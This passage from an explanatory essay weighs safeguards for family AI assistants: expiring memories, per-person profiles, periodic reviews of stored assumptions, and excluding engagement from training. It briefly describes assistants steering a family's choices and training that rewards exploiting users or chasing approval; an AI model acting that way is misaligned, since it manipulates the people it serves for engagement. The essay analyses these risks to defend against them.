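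Trials suggest that removing an assistant's memories may not reduce its influence much, at least over a few weeks. Giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes in the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues and the four-week study by Kirk and colleagues. In the five-day study, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions in a final task, but this was another exploratory result.

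Letting stored preferences expire also has practical drawbacks. Families would have to repeat themselves, and the assistant must not forget a nut allergy. If the delivery default stays in place, the assistant will relearn the same preference within weeks. Deleting old records could also destroy the evidence that the family once liked to cook. A developer could keep a dated copy of the first preferences for comparison, without letting the assistant use it. The developer could also record whether the family volunteered each new preference or accepted it as a suggestion.

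### Separate profiles and family reviews

A separate profile for each family member would stop the teenager's 60 requests for rap from being treated as the whole family's taste. There is modest evidence that people like such tailoring. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), people compared responses to everyday situations from a personalised assistant and a standard one, and preferred the personalised response in 62% of comparisons. The paper also concludes that learning from a large population can identify which preferences commonly matter, such as when an assistant should speak and how much it should do unasked, but can't fully determine what each user wants. That supports keeping individual profiles, although the study did not test families sharing one device.

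Separate profiles require the assistant to identify who is speaking and keep more information about each person, including children. They also don't help much with decisions the family makes together, such as what to have for dinner, because they don't specify how to combine different people's preferences. They protect quiet members from a louder one, but not from an assistant whose training rewards it for exploiting what it knows about them.

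Families could also review what the assistant has stored. Every few months, it might list its main assumptions about them, when it formed each one, and how often it had suggested something before they asked for it. The parents might then see that 28 of their 30 deliveries began with the assistant's suggestion and decide to change the default. Akbulut and colleagues recommend letting people find and remove personal information they have shared with an AI system, particularly if they no longer endorse having shared it, but they did not test whether this changes anything.

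People seem to need the list because their impressions of what information an assistant has about them are unreliable. In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues found that among people whose chatbot had no memory of them, those with a warmer version rated it about 13 points higher out of 100 for personalisation.

A review takes time and may start arguments. A teenager may not want parents to read a list of requests, so each person needs a private section as well as a shared one. The review can also become another default, because a tired parent who hears twelve preferences and is asked whether they are all correct will probably say yes. It would be better to ask about a few important ones without filling in the answers beforehand, and to treat no reply as no evidence. Even then, a review depends on people's judgement of their own preferences.

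### Leaving engagement out of training

The most direct safeguard against this incentive is for developers to stop rewarding the assistant in training when the family talks to it more, buys more or keeps using it. They would also have to stop using these measures of engagement to choose between versions of the assistant, since that can reward the same behaviour.

The long-horizon simulation and Meta's experience with heart reactions are fairly good evidence that engagement can mislead, but there is much weaker evidence that leaving it out is enough. Developers would need another signal, and approval can also reward the wrong replies, as the thumbs-up ratings for Claude suggested. Developers who use ratings should at least collect them again after the novelty has worn off.

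Excluding engagement data from the signal would be expensive, because companies collect it in huge quantities at almost no cost and many earn money when engagement rises. The data also helps developers find faults, since a family that suddenly stops using an assistant may have a good reason. Developers could keep the records for that purpose, investigate sharp changes in either direction, and ask the families what happened, without rewarding the assistant for increasing engagement.
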